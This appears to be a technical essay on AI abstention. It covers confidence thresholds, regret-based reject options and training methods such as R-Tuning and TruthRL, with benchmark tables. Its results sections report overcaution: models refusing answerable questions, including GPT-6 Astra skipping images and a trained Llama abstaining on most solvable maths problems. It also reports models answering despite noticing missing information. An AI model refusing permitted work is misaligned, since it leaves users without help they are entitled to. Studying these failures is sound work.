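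The 24% averages only two pairs of models, as *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) notes, so it is a narrow basis for a general claim. Later work supports the direction of the effect. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues, 2026) compared reasoning and ordinary versions of open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. The gap between answering well and abstaining well was larger in the reasoning versions, even though the prompt warned that information might be missing. All the reasoning models were also worse at abstaining than the 83 people whose results the researchers analysed. The models usually identified the missing information within the first quarter of their reasoning and then carried on.

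*The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026), which paired robot instructions with images, found a similar effect of reasoning in the GPT-5.4 family. Across six models, the abstention rate was 41.3% when the object in the instruction was missing but only 2.6% when the instruction could refer to several objects.

How well a model challenges false premises depends heavily on its developer. BullshitBench tests this with 100 nonsensical questions on subjects such as medicine and finance. Arena, a site that compares AI models, reports that Anthropic's Claude 4.5 and 4.6 models were far better than the others at challenging these questions, and takes this as a sign that training choices matter. In *BullshitBench v2*, petergpt reports that the chat version of GPT-5.5 clearly pushed back on 34 of the 100.

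The most recent results suggest that some models now abstain too much. *EarthRecord* (2026) tested models on questions about satellite images and let them reply "insufficient evidence". That was the correct reply to 12 questions, which were each asked three times, and ten models each gave it in at least 30 of the 36 runs. But GPT-6 Astra also abstained in 38.8% of runs on answerable questions about recognising features in the images. In most of those runs it hadn't looked at an image. It declined 25 of these questions in all three attempts, and Claude Opus 5.5 answered 12 of those 25 correctly every time. The evidence was available for these questions, so the model should have looked at it instead of abstaining.

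So the AbstentionBench results no longer describe all leading models. Some can recognise insufficient evidence when "insufficient evidence" is one of the permitted answers, though this is easier than noticing that evidence is missing in an ordinary conversation.

### Abstaining when more data would help

Statisticians distinguish *aleatoric* uncertainty, which comes from randomness, from *epistemic* uncertainty, which comes from a lack of knowledge. In *Epistemic Reject Option Prediction*, Franc and Paplham (2025) propose abstaining only because of epistemic uncertainty. Their system abstains when its expected performance is much worse than that of an ideal predictor that uses the true probabilities.

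Let D be the training data, x the question, y the true answer and θ the unknown process that produces the answers. H(x, D) is the best prediction from the data, and h(x, θ) is the best prediction for someone who knows θ. With ℓ as the loss from a prediction, the expected regret is

E(x, D) = 𝔼[ℓ(y, H(x, D)) − ℓ(y, h(x, θ))],

where 𝔼 averages over the values of θ and y that are still possible given x and D, weighted by their probabilities. The system answers if E is at most δ, the cost of abstaining, and otherwise abstains. Its total expected loss T is A + E, where A is the loss that even the ideal predictor would expect.

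Suppose a system has to predict how two coins will land, and a wrong prediction has a loss of 1. The first coin is fair, and the system has this information. The second is bent and lands on one side 90% of the time, but the system has no information about which side.

| Coin | Confidence | Total T | Randomness A | Regret E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Bent | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 |

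With δ = 0.2, the system makes a prediction for the fair coin and abstains on the bent one. A confidence threshold could not separate the two coins, because the system's confidence is the same for both. A few practice throws would improve its prediction for the bent coin but not for the fair one.

A cut-off on regret isn't automatically less arbitrary, because the user still has to specify δ. But δ has a clear meaning if abstaining passes the question to somebody who knows θ and charges δ. Passing it on then has an expected loss of A + δ and answering has an expected loss of A + E, so the system should answer when E is at most δ. If nobody knows more and abstaining has a fixed loss, the system should compare that loss with T instead, which is Chow's rule again. A person about to bet £60 on the fair coin needs to know that the odds are even, and a prediction of "heads" is useless to them although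 its regret is zero. The right measure therefore depends on what happens after the system abstains.

Some applications need to limit both quantities. In a follow-up, Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*, prove that the best rule for limiting both average loss and average regret is a threshold on

(1 − λ)·A + λ·E,

with λ between 0.5 and 1. At 0.5 this is equivalent to using T, and at 1 it is regret alone. The designer doesn't have to pick λ directly, because it follows from the two limits, but somebody has to set those.

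Estimating regret is also difficult. Franc and Paplham tested their rule only on artificial data, where they could calculate everything exactly. The rule had the lowest regret at every training set size, as it was designed to do. Paplhám and colleagues compared fourteen methods on data, such as photographs, that several people had labelled. Some methods that ranked highest on one common test of epistemic uncertainty ranked lowest on another.

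Regret also doesn't capture some of the reasons in the first table. Suppose a system knows exactly how dogs' weights vary, but not the weight of the dog it is treating. More training data wouldn't improve its guess at the dose, so its regret is zero and it would prescribe for a typical dog. The missing weight counts as randomness, even though the owner could supply it in seconds.

### Sorting by reason instead of subject

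Premise 3 of the argument is that a system must recognise its context, and the proposed way to do this was a classifier that sorts questions by subject. That classifier would label "Is ibuprofen safe with this blood-pressure tablet?" as health and raise the threshold. It wouldn't detect that the user hasn't named the tablet, so the system would abstain when it should ask which tablet it is. Even with perfectly chosen thresholds for every subject, a system would still need to sort questions separately by the reason for not answering.

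This seems to support the argument, because another classifier adds more category boundaries. Kirichenko and colleagues say that their six scenarios overlap and don't cover every case. A visitor who asks when the last bus leaves may not have said which day he means, and may wrongly assume that buses run on Sundays. But the system doesn't have to put the question in one category, because a single reply can deal with both problems: "11.40 on weekdays, and there are none on Sundays."

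The new classifier doesn't need an arbitrary threshold either. Let f be the probability that the question about the king has a false premise. Suppose the system has a 0.9 chance of being right if the premise is true, and loses 3 points for any wrong answer, including one that accepts a false premise. Challenging a false premise earns 1 point, and challenging a true one loses 1. Answering has an expected score of 0.6·(1 − f) − 3f, which is above zero when f is below one sixth. Challenging has an expected score of 2f − 1, which is above zero when f is above one half. In between, the system should say that it doesn't know. Both cut-offs follow from the scores, as the single threshold did earlier.

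Many of these reasons are also easier to check than a question's subject. Whether Britain had a king in 1890 is a matter of fact, but classifying a question about leftover rice as "medical" depends partly on convention. However, "subjective" is about as vague as "medical".

Alternatively, a system could decide whether to answer without sorting cases by reason. *Answering the Wrong Question* (2026) treats these failures as cases where the model answers a different question from the one the user asked, for example by supplying a weight for the dog. The system could compare the two questions and abstain if they differ, but it would still need to identify the reason to choose a helpful reply.

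*EARS* (2026) cites an earlier benchmark, ConfuseBench, which showed that language models struggle to identify why they are uncertain. A model that recognises the reason may still answer, so *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (2026) separately measures how often a model notices that information is missing and how often it then abstains.

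## Training a model to abstain

Developers can train a model to abstain by showing it examples of abstention or by rewarding it for abstaining when it would otherwise be wrong. They can also leave the model unchanged and train a second component to withhold its bad answers. With the first two methods, developers don't have to write a threshold such as 0.75 into the finished system, so a learned rule can look less arbitrary than a written one.

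### Learning from labelled examples

Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023), in *R-Tuning*, taught language models to express doubt by changing the examples they learned from. For the bus question, a training step works like this:

1. The developer asks the model once when the last bus leaves and compares its answer with the correct one, 11.40.
2. If the model was right, the developer writes an example that gives the answer "11.40" and ends with "I am sure". If it was wrong, the example still gives "11.40" but ends with "I am unsure".
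3. Training makes the answer and the closing words more probable.

These steps still imply a threshold. Suppose the model is right on 720 of 1,000 similar questions. Then 720 examples end in "sure" and 280 in "unsure", and a model that fits them well gives "sure" a probability of 0.72. If it always outputs the more likely word, it outputs "sure" whenever its chance of being right is above 0.5.

Zhang and colleagues also tried a version that sorts the questions without using correct answers. The model answered each question ten times, and the researchers labelled the half of the questions with the most varied answers "unsure". A question's label therefore depends on the other questions in the training set. If a developer adds 1,000 easy questions to 1,000 harder ones, all the harder ones become "unsure", including those that were "sure" before.

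Average precision, the measure used here, is high when a model's most confident answers are mostly correct. On MMLU exam subjects that were absent from training, LLaMA-13B scored 77.4 with this method and 67.4 with ordinary training. But on unfamiliar topics in ParaRel, another question set, LLaMA-7B scored lower with the method (74.6) than without it (78.1).

Training a model to abstain often makes it refuse questions it could have answered. *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice* (2024) attributes this partly to conflicting labels. When a preset cut-off decides which answers become "I don't know", two questions that the model processes similarly can fall on opposite sides of it. The model then learns to refuse both.

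Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, found an extreme case when they built their own version of R-Tuning for comparison. They labelled a question "I don't know" only if the model failed it 256 times in a row. A question that the model gets right 1% of the time has a 92% chance of not receiving that label, so the accuracy cut-off was close to zero. Yet after this training, Llama-3.1-8B abstained on 91.3% of the school mathematics problems in GSM8K, a set on which it had previously solved 83.0%. The cut-off in the labels is therefore a poor guide to the threshold that the trained model will apply to other questions.

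### Three rewards and one threshold

TruthRL uses reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. With these rewards, the threshold formula gives t = (0 + 1) / (1 + 1) = 0.5.

In one training step, the model produces a group of responses to the same question, and training compares each response's reward with the group's average. Suppose four responses to the bus question are "11.40", "I don't know", "11.20" and "11.00". Their rewards are 1, 0, −1 and −1, which average −0.25. Subtracting the average gives 1.25, 0.25, −0.75 and −0.75. Training makes responses with positive results more likely and the others less likely, so it raises the probability of "11.40" most and that of "I don't know" a little. If the other three responses had all been correct, the average would have been 0.75 and "I don't know" would have become less likely.

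Wei and colleagues compared this with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and −1 for anything else. "I don't know" then scores the same as a wrong answer such as "11.20", so the implied confidence threshold is zero. They trained models with both rewards on CRAG, a set of factual questions, and let the models consult retrieved documents. The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B.

| Training | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
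|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% |
| R-Tuning | 48.4% | 33.1% | 18.5% |
| Rewards of 1 and −1 | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
| Rewards of 1, 0 and −1 | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |

The third reward halved the wrong answers and lowered accuracy by less than four percentage points. The model abstained on 84.5% of the questions that almost no method could answer. The benefit was smaller on MuSiQue, whose questions require several steps. The model answered 15.0% of them correctly and 15.9% incorrectly, so it would have scored slightly higher by never answering.

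Wei and colleagues also varied the reward for abstaining and concluded that 0 gives the best balance. But they scored the three models by subtracting wrong answers from correct ones, which sets the threshold at 0.5. The last three columns below score the same results at each of the three thresholds by giving an abstention −0.5, 0 or 0.5 points.

| Reward for abstaining | Implied t | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Score at t = 0.25 | Score at t = 0.5 | Score at t = 0.75 |
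|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.25 | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% | 23.1 | 30.8 | 38.5 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% | 25.2 | 37.2 | 49.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% | 17.9 | 34.7 | 51.6 |

At a threshold of 0.75, the model trained with a reward of 0.5 for abstaining does best. For someone who thinks an error is three times as bad as a correct answer is good, the experiment therefore gives no reason to prefer a reward of 0. In their definition of truthfulness, Wei and colleagues accept that the weight on abstention depends on how people will use the model.

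The training algorithm can also move the threshold away from the one the rewards imply. GRPO, the algorithm behind TruthRL, subtracts the group's mean reward from each response's reward, then divides by the group's standard deviation. Suppose a right answer earns 1, a wrong answer −1 and an abstention 0.5, which implies a threshold of 0.75. In a group with one answer and one abstention, GRPO converts the rewards to +1 for the answer and −1 for the abstention if the answer is right, and the reverse if it is wrong. Right and wrong answers then carry equal weight, so the threshold drops to 0.5. In a group with four answers and four abstentions, the same calculation gives a threshold of about 0.65. If abstaining earns 0, the threshold stays at 0.5 by symmetry.

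### Rewards that follow a stated threshold

A model with a single learned threshold can't suit both a hospital and a pub quiz. In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026), Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues therefore stated a threshold t in each question's instructions and made the reward depend on it. The rewards were the scores given earlier for a user with threshold t: 1 − t for a correct answer, −t for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining.

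For each question, the model produced eight responses. The training compared the reward of each response with the average reward of the others in its group, without dividing by the standard deviation. Suppose six responses are correct, one is wrong and one is "I don't know". The other seven earn an average of 6/7 − t, and the abstention earns 0, so its figure is

0 − (6/7 − t) = t − 6/7.

With t = 0.6 this is about −0.26, so the model becomes less likely to abstain on such questions. With t = 0.9 it is about +0.04, so the model becomes slightly more likely to abstain. In effect, the training estimates the probability of a correct answer as 6/7 and compares it with t.

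Now suppose the eighth response is a wrong answer instead of an abstention. With t = 0.6, correct answers earn 0.4 and wrong ones −0.6. With t = 0.9, they earn 0.1 and −0.9. Every reward and the average fall by 0.3, so the differences from the average stay at about +0.29 for a correct answer and −0.86 for a wrong one. The training step still favours correct answers over wrong ones, but it doesn't depend on t. The model can learn how heavily errors are penalised only from groups that contain both answers and abstentions.

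Such groups can be rare. If a model abstains in 2% of its responses to a question, all eight responses will be answers 85% of the time. Groups in which every response is an abstention also provide no training signal, since all the rewards are 0. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes abstention training that included both questions the model knew the answer to and questions it didn't. This avoided groups with saturated rewards, which the training software discards. Abstention training made up about 3% of that model's reinforcement learning.

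Terven and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B on questions from TriviaQA in four ways, which they designed to test three choices.

- **Group size.** One version compared responses in groups of four and another in groups of eight, with the same total number of responses.
- **Exposure.** In these two versions, each question always had the same threshold during training. A third version showed each question with all three training thresholds, 0.60, 0.75 and 0.90.
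- **Penalty.** A fourth version had the same varied instructions as the third, but its rewards always used 0.75.

They ran each version with three random seeds, which are different starting points for the random choices in training. They tested all of them at thresholds of 0.65 and 0.85, which were not used in training.

### A selector that checks the answers

In the same study, Terven and colleagues tried a different approach, in which the original model always answers and a separate *selector* decides whether the user sees the answer. The selector is a copy of the model with a small set of trainable parameters. The researchers collected 8,000 examples, four answers to each of 2,000 questions, and marked each answer right or wrong.

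In each training step, the selector receives a question and an answer, such as "11.40", and estimates the probability that the answer is correct. If it estimates 0.6, training raises the estimate in proportion to the shortfall of 0.4 when the answer is right, and lowers it in proportion to 0.6 when the answer is wrong. If 72% of answers to similar questions are right, the increases and decreases balance when 0.72 × (1 − estimate) equals 0.28 × estimate, which happens at an estimate of 0.72.

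This training does not use the threshold t. The system adjusts its estimates using 500 separate questions, then gives an answer if its estimate is above t and otherwise replies "I don't know". Terven and colleagues compared the selector with a filter that needs less compute. For the filter, they asked the original model whether its answer was true and calibrated the result on the same 500 questions.

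The table shows averages over the two test thresholds, and over the three seeds for the trained systems. A score above zero means the system did better than one that always abstains.

| System | Score, TriviaQA | Coverage | Selective risk | Score, NQ-Open | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, told the threshold | −0.141 | 79.4% | 42.9% | −0.279 | 57.1% | 74.1% |
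| Groups of four, one threshold | −0.009 | 27.5% | 28.7% | −0.038 | 12.8% | 55.6% |
| Groups of eight, one threshold | −0.001 | 31.0% | 25.7% | −0.036 | 12.5% | 54.1% |
| Groups of eight, three thresholds | 0.009 | 27.6% | 22.1% | −0.023 | 10.0% | 48.5% |
| Groups of eight, fixed penalty | −0.027 | 46.3% | 31.0% | −0.077 | 23.4% | 58.5% |
| Calibrated filter | 0.024 | 20.2% | 23.0% | −0.031 | 10.7% | 63.6% |
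| Selector | 0.042 | 30.9% | 14.5% | −0.012 | 9.5% | 43.0% |

Averaged across thresholds on TriviaQA, the selector answered about 50% more questions than the filter, and a smaller share of its answers were wrong. It scored 0.018 points more per question (99% interval 0.010 to 0.026) and scored higher with all three seeds. At a threshold of 0.65, both systems had coverage of about 40%, but the selector's risk was 16.2%, compared with 23.0% for the filter. At 0.85, the filter released only two answers out of 2,000, while the selector released 20.9% with a risk of 11.3%.

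When Terven and colleagues used the selector's 8,000 extra training examples to readjust the filter's single score, the filter's results barely changed, so the extra data alone doesn't explain the selector's result. The selector had learned to rank answers better. Given a randomly chosen right answer and a randomly chosen wrong one, it gave the right one the higher estimate 85% of the time, compared with 78% for the original model.

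The reinforcement-learning comparisons were much less conclusive. Each of the three choices seemed to help on average, but all three 99% intervals included zero. Making the penalty follow the stated threshold had the largest apparent effect, 0.036 points, with an interval from −0.022 to 0.084. It helped with two seeds and hurt with the third. All four versions scored far better than the original model with a threshold in its instructions, but none did as well on TriviaQA as the calibrated filter, which required no model training. In an earlier round of experiments, Qwen3-14B scored 0.167 points more on TriviaQA after training with a penalty that followed the threshold than after training with the usual rewards of 1 and 0.

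The trained models also responded weakly to the threshold. When Terven and colleagues raised it from 0.60 to 0.95 on a panel of 200 TriviaQA questions, coverage fell only from 29.8% to 24.5% for the version trained with three thresholds, compared with a fall from 45.7% to 1.3% for the selector. At 0.95, about a quarter of the three-threshold version's answers were still wrong. On the main TriviaQA test, raising the threshold from 0.65 to 0.85 lowered coverage by 2.0 percentage points in that version and by 2.2 points in the version with a fixed penalty. Because the fixed-penalty version responded about as much, the small response isn't evidence that the models had learned the varying penalty for errors.

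Every system scored below zero on NQ-Open, which contains similar factual questions from another source. The selector ranked those answers better than the original model did, but its probabilities were calibrated on TriviaQA and were too high for the new questions. Even at the lower threshold, 45.7% of the answers it released were wrong. Without recalibration, abstaining on every new question would have scored higher than using the selector.

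Some of those errors came from the automatic grader, which accepted only answers that matched a reference after minor tidying. A review of 150 responses found 40 correct answers that the grader had marked wrong. Correcting these grades barely changed the result on TriviaQA and raised the selector's score on NQ-Open to −0.004, too close to zero to tell whether answering helped or hurt. One person did the review with suggestions from ChatGPT, and most responses remained unchecked.

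Grading errors matter even more during training, because they change the implied threshold. If a grader marks a tenth of correct answers as wrong, a model with probability p of being right has only a 0.9p chance of being rewarded. With t = 0.85, answering then has a higher expected reward than abstaining only when p is above 0.85 / 0.9, or about 0.94. The effective threshold is therefore higher than the 0.85 in the reward formula, although nobody chose to raise it.

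Three seeds, one small model and a short training run are weak evidence about reinforcement learning in general. TruthRL achieved larger gains with different data and a language model as grader. In Terven and colleagues' experiments, the selector performed better than reinforcement learning and took less time, with 1.9 hours for three runs compared with 23.7 hours for twelve reinforcement-learning runs.

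### The thresholds in published rewards

The table applies the threshold formula to the rewards described so far and to two ways of scoring tests.

| Scheme | Correct | Abstain | Wrong | Implied t |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy alone | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| TruthRL with two rewards | 1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| TruthRL | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0.5 |
| Anthropic's net score | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0.5 |
| Terven and colleagues, fixed penalty | 0.25 | 0 | −0.75 | 0.75 |
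| Terven and colleagues, varying penalty | 1 − t | 0 | −t | t |

*The Missing "I Don't Know"* points out that a model can learn a test's threshold directly when developers also train on the test's questions. It gives GSM8K as an example, where any response without the right number earns zero. Training on those rewards teaches the model a threshold of zero, even if the developer only wanted to improve its arithmetic.

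*AA-Omniscience* (2025), which covers factual knowledge in professional and academic fields, is one test that penalizes errors. Its index scores a wrong answer below an abstention, so its confidence threshold is above zero. The *Beam Model Technical Report* gives accuracy, wrong answers and abstentions on this test separately, because a single index can't show whether a model errs too often or abstains too much. Separate figures also let readers apply their own penalty.

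Stating a penalty has not yet made leading models cautious enough, as their negative scores in the open-rubric experiment showed.

### Thresholds that nobody wrote

Most models in use have had several kinds of training, and no single reward explains when they abstain. Kumaran and colleagues measured the result from outside. Their experiment had four phases:

1. The models answered 1,000 questions with four options each and no way to abstain, which gave their confidence in each answer.
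2. They answered the same questions with a fifth option, to abstain, and an instruction to be careful.
3. The researchers changed the internal activity of one model, Gemma 3 27B, to raise or lower its confidence.
4. The instructions stated a threshold, from 0% to 100% in steps of ten.

In the second phase, the researchers fitted a curve relating confidence to the chance of abstaining, and read each model's implied threshold from it. The last column below converts this threshold, t, into an error penalty, L = t / (1 − t).

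| Model | Abstained | Implied threshold | Implied penalty L |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 56.6% | 77% | 3.3 |
| DeepSeek 671B | 82.0% | 74.2% | 2.9 |
| Qwen 80B | 43.8% | 67.5% | 2.1 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 27.2% | 38.6% | 0.6 |

All four models had the same instructions and questions, but Gemma behaved as if an error lost 0.6 points, and GPT-4o as if it lost more than 3. A user's reasons for wanting an answer would have been the same whichever model they used, so at most one of these thresholds can be right for a given user. The researchers left out a fifth model, Llama 3.1 70B, because it abstained on only 4% of questions.

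The figures depend on the wording of the instructions and on the statistical model used. The AI models were warned that some questions might have no correct option, although all of them had one, so some abstentions may reflect suspicion about the question more than doubt about the answer. GPT-4o's figure is also less certain than the others, because the published coefficients put its threshold at about 56% for a curve based on confidence alone and about 77% for a fuller statistical model with several other factors. Every AI model switched gradually between abstaining and answering. GPT-4o's chance of abstaining fell by about 12 percentage points for each 10-point rise in confidence.

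The third phase tested whether confidence causes abstention or merely accompanies it. The researchers took 25 questions on which Gemma was confident and 25 on which it wasn't. It had answered all 50 correctly. They calculated the average difference in internal activity between the two groups, then added or subtracted this difference while the model processed 500 other questions. The model abstained on about 28% of questions without any adjustment, 66.5% with the strongest adjustment towards low confidence, and 7.0% with the strongest towards high confidence.

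This is good evidence that the researchers found something that controls abstention, but it is harder to tell whether it is confidence alone. They picked the 50 questions by the gap between the model's confidence in its best answer and the probability it gave to the fifth option, so the difference in activity may include an inclination to choose that option. They attribute 67% of the effect to a shift in confidence and 26% to a change in the decision rule, but their measure of the shift also includes the probability of the fifth option, and that probability nearly determines whether the model abstains.

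In the fourth phase, all four models abstained more as the stated threshold rose, but most did so unevenly. A model that was 80% confident in its answer and followed its instructions exactly would switch from answering to abstaining when the stated threshold reached 80%.

| Model | Stated threshold at which a model with 80% confidence is as likely to abstain as to answer |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek 671B | 75.7% |
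| Qwen 80B | 67.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 53.5% |
| GPT-4o | 46% |

According to the fitted figures, GPT-4o needed about 54% confidence to answer when the stated threshold was zero, and about 82% when it was 50%. The stated threshold seems to have added to caution the model already had. The instructions may also have made it more cautious, because they described abstaining as asking an all-knowing model for advice. Such advice is more useful than no answer, which justifies a higher threshold than the stated one.

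Gemma hardly reacted to the original wording and abstained on fewer than 5% of questions at stated thresholds below 80%. The researchers generated 20 paraphrases and kept the one that made the model abstain every time at a threshold of 100%. Gemma's figure in the table was therefore measured with unusually favourable wording.

### Three things a rule could learn

A threshold rule needs the probability of being right, an estimate of the stakes and a judgement of how much those stakes matter. Training can in principle supply all three, but the evidence for each is very different.

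Models can learn to estimate the probability that an answer is correct. The selector did so on TriviaQA, as did the model trained with the reward for stated confidence, but both sets of estimates became less reliable on new kinds of question. This part of the rule isn't arbitrary, because a developer can check the estimates against the share of answers that are correct.

None of the training experiments above shows a model learning the stakes from context. TruthRL deducts one point for any error, so the model cannot learn from the penalty that a mistake about ibuprofen is worse than one about a film. Terven and colleagues varied the penalty but stated it in the instructions. A developer could instead deduct 19 points for medical errors and 1 for trivia errors without telling the model. A model with a confidence of 0.72 would then gain 0.44 points on average by answering a trivia question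 and lose 4.6 by answering a medical one, so it could learn to treat them differently. The estimates of harm described earlier could supply the penalties, though the model would still be learning to recognise stakes that somebody had already assigned.

To learn the values themselves, developers would have to find out how much worse an error is than abstaining, either from people's judgements or from what happens to them. Developers already train chatbots on human ratings of their replies, which may be one source of the implied thresholds. Kumaran and colleagues suggest that the differences between models reflect different implicit values for errors and abstentions, but leave open whether these come from human ratings, the training objectives or something else.

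Ratings are an unreliable guide to how harmful errors are because raters can't penalize errors they don't notice. Suppose raters give a correct answer 1 point, an abstention 0 and an error −3, which implies a confidence threshold of 0.75. If they miss half of the errors and give those 1 point as well, an error earns −1 on average, and the model learns a threshold of 0.5, which is lower than any of the raters wanted. Learning from the consequences of answers would avoid this if the developer could observe them, but a visitor who misses the last bus because of a wrong answer rarely reports it.

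A learned rule is therefore only as well justified as the rewards behind it. TruthRL's rewards are easy to inspect and criticize because they are three numbers. The trained model is harder to inspect, because grading errors, group size or new questions can make its threshold differ from the one the rewards imply.

Kumaran and colleagues also found that confidence in the usual sense explains only part of the decision to abstain. A model's verbal confidence rating helped predict whether it would abstain, even after the researchers accounted for the probability it gave to its answer. Yet these ratings barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones. In Gemma, internal activity before an answer predicted later abstention better than both confidence measures together, but the researchers couldn't identify the extra information. It might be a good reason to abstain that no written rule includes,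 or an irrelevant feature of the answer options.

Someone who distrusts a written threshold of 0.75 can ask its author for reasons and propose 0.8. Nobody can explain why Gemma's threshold is 38.6%, and finding that number took 1,000 questions and a fitted curve that may not hold for other instructions. A developer can raise a selector's threshold from 0.75 to 0.9 by changing one number, but making the same change in a model trained with fixed rewards would require choosing new rewards, retraining the model and then measuring whether its threshold had moved.
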